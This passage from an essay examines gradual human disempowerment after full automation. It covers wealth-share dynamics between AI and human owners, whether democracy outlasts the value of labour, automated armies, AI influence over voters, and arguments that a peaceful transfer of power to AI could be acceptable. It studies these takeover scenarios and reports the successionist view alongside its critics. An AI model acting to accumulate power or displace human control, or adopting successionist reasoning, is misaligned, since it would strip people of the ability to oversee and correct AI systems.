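The earlier equation for transfers shows how much a feedback of this sort could matter. If AI wealth grows five percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and a tax moves 2% of it to humans each year, the AI share settles at 60%. That calculation holds the tax rate fixed. Suppose instead that the rate falls in proportion to the human share of wealth, because people who own less have less say over taxes. The rate is then τ(1 − s), where s is the AI share and τ is the rate when AI systems own almost nothing, and the share equation becomes

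ds/dt = s × (1 − s) × (g − τ)

The share no longer settles at a level between 0 and 100%. With a gap g of five points and an initial rate τ of 2%, AI systems go from 1% of all wealth to half in 153 years, and their share then keeps rising towards 100%. Only an initial rate above 5% would stop them, and voters would have to impose it while the problem still looked tiny. If political influence did not depend on wealth, the ceiling of 60% would return. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep control of the state after losing most of their economic weight.

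### Whether democracy can outlast the value of labour

Christiano's assumption that humans can match an AI's strategies matters less if humans can forbid those strategies. He notes that a large coalition of humans could stop a minority from doing something bad without having to do the same thing. Such a coalition could also take back an advantage the minority has gained, for example by taxing savers.

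Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier, as long as democracy lasted. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, and full automation would remove that reason. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so they might equalise it without setting a precedent for wider attacks on individual rights.

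Whether democracy would last is harder to say. According to one influential theory, which Trammell and Patel trace to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise. If so, workers who are no longer needed would lose their political power too. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that states have needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers, and cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that became democracies partly because they had invested in their citizens. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's incentives to care about humans and entrench those who already have power.

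Oil states are imperfect evidence for what would happen to existing democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example can't show that democracy would survive if they stopped.

Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because others need them for production or because they can destroy things. The ability to destroy may remain widespread even when the ability to produce does not. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This blackmail is illegal, but they regard its illegality as a political fact that people could change. They hope for a system in which ordinary people have enough of this power to demand a say in the laws but not enough to bring down the world. They compare this power to physical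 fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to maintain on purpose at the gym. They accept that a ruling elite with a robotic army might suppress revolts much more easily, and that nobody should expect democracy to survive by default.

Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that human control of the state has several supports: humans do the state's thinking and staff its army and police, and citizens can revolt and vote in elections. He expects dependence on humans to fall in all these respects at roughly the same time as labour's share of income. He argued that the threat of a virus would not replace these supports, because a virus endangers people but not a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, he added, it would give the state a reason to have fewer people at large. He allows that violence might still matter in the short term.

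The reply is strongest where AI systems are the owners. An AI owner can't catch the virus as a human billionaire could, so people would need some way to damage power stations or data centres instead. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit and expects the human share of useful capacity for violence to fall to zero along with the human share of capital.

The argument is weaker on timing. Companies replace workers when it pays, but governments choose whom to arm, and a country could keep human soldiers by law for decades after most other jobs had gone. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this would be dangerous if rivals had automated armies. They also point out that autocrats would welcome forces that never refuse an order. Whether AI soldiers would protect a democracy might then depend on whom they were built to obey. They could defend voters who had no other leverage if they followed the constitution,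 but an army that followed the president would remove one of the oldest checks on her power. Nobody has yet tested either arrangement, and building soldiers that follow the constitution would require solving alignment.

AI systems could also shape what voters want, so that a majority could win every vote without deciding much. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. He suggests that laws might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, as they now protect children, though this would mean giving up some of the freedom that liberal societies assume.

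### Whether a vanishing share is bad in itself

If total wealth grows a million-fold while the human share falls from 99% to 1%, humans have about 10,000 times as much wealth as before, but about 99% of it worldwide goes to purposes that humans did not choose.

For someone who cares about how well people live, this is an excellent outcome. Mowshowitz roughly agrees, provided that politics is stable, and cites a recent review in *Nature* of many studies, which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being. One reader of his essay joked that this was the opinion of a "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors". Mowshowitz's condition about stable politics is meant to cover that danger. Someone who holds this view would object strongly to a 1% share, but only if the owners of the other 99% could take it away.

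The same outcome looks terrible to someone who cares about the distant future and values each additional galaxy as much as the last. She would lose nearly everything she hoped for, even if every human lived in luxury. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that humanity's inability to direct resources to its chosen ends would be an enormous loss of potential, even if the quality of life never fell below its current level.

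People already give up this kind of influence to their descendants. A sixteenth-century nobleman with firm views about the future had little hope of imposing them on the present. Christiano isn't very troubled by such changes between generations. He feels an obligation to give the next generation the freedom that earlier ones gave his, and he thinks his successors may be wiser. He is much less sure when the same sympathy should extend to AI.

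Some people argue that sophisticated AI systems with goals of their own may deserve a share in the future as much as human children do, and that preferring humans as such is a form of prejudice. They think a violent takeover would be wrong, but a peaceful and gradual transfer of power could be acceptable, much as the rise of other classes was acceptable to aristocrats who came to care about more than their own rank. Mowshowitz doesn't go so far, but he finds it odd to insist that all human minds have a right to roughly equal wealth while more capable AI minds have none.

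Critics reply that anyone can make a defeat painless by deciding to value whatever the winner values, which is no reason to think the defeat was good. They add that humans who extend moral concern to AI systems have no assurance that the systems will do the same for them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea might spread anyway because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and an ideology that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This could explain the idea's popularity, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

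The dispute depends partly on what the AI systems would be like. If they had experiences that mattered morally and used their wealth to live well, the 99% would not be wasted, even by the standards of someone who cares about the distant future. Hardly anyone in the debate would defend the transfer if the systems felt nothing and filled the galaxies with paperclips. People would have to judge which description was more accurate before they gave up the power to change course.
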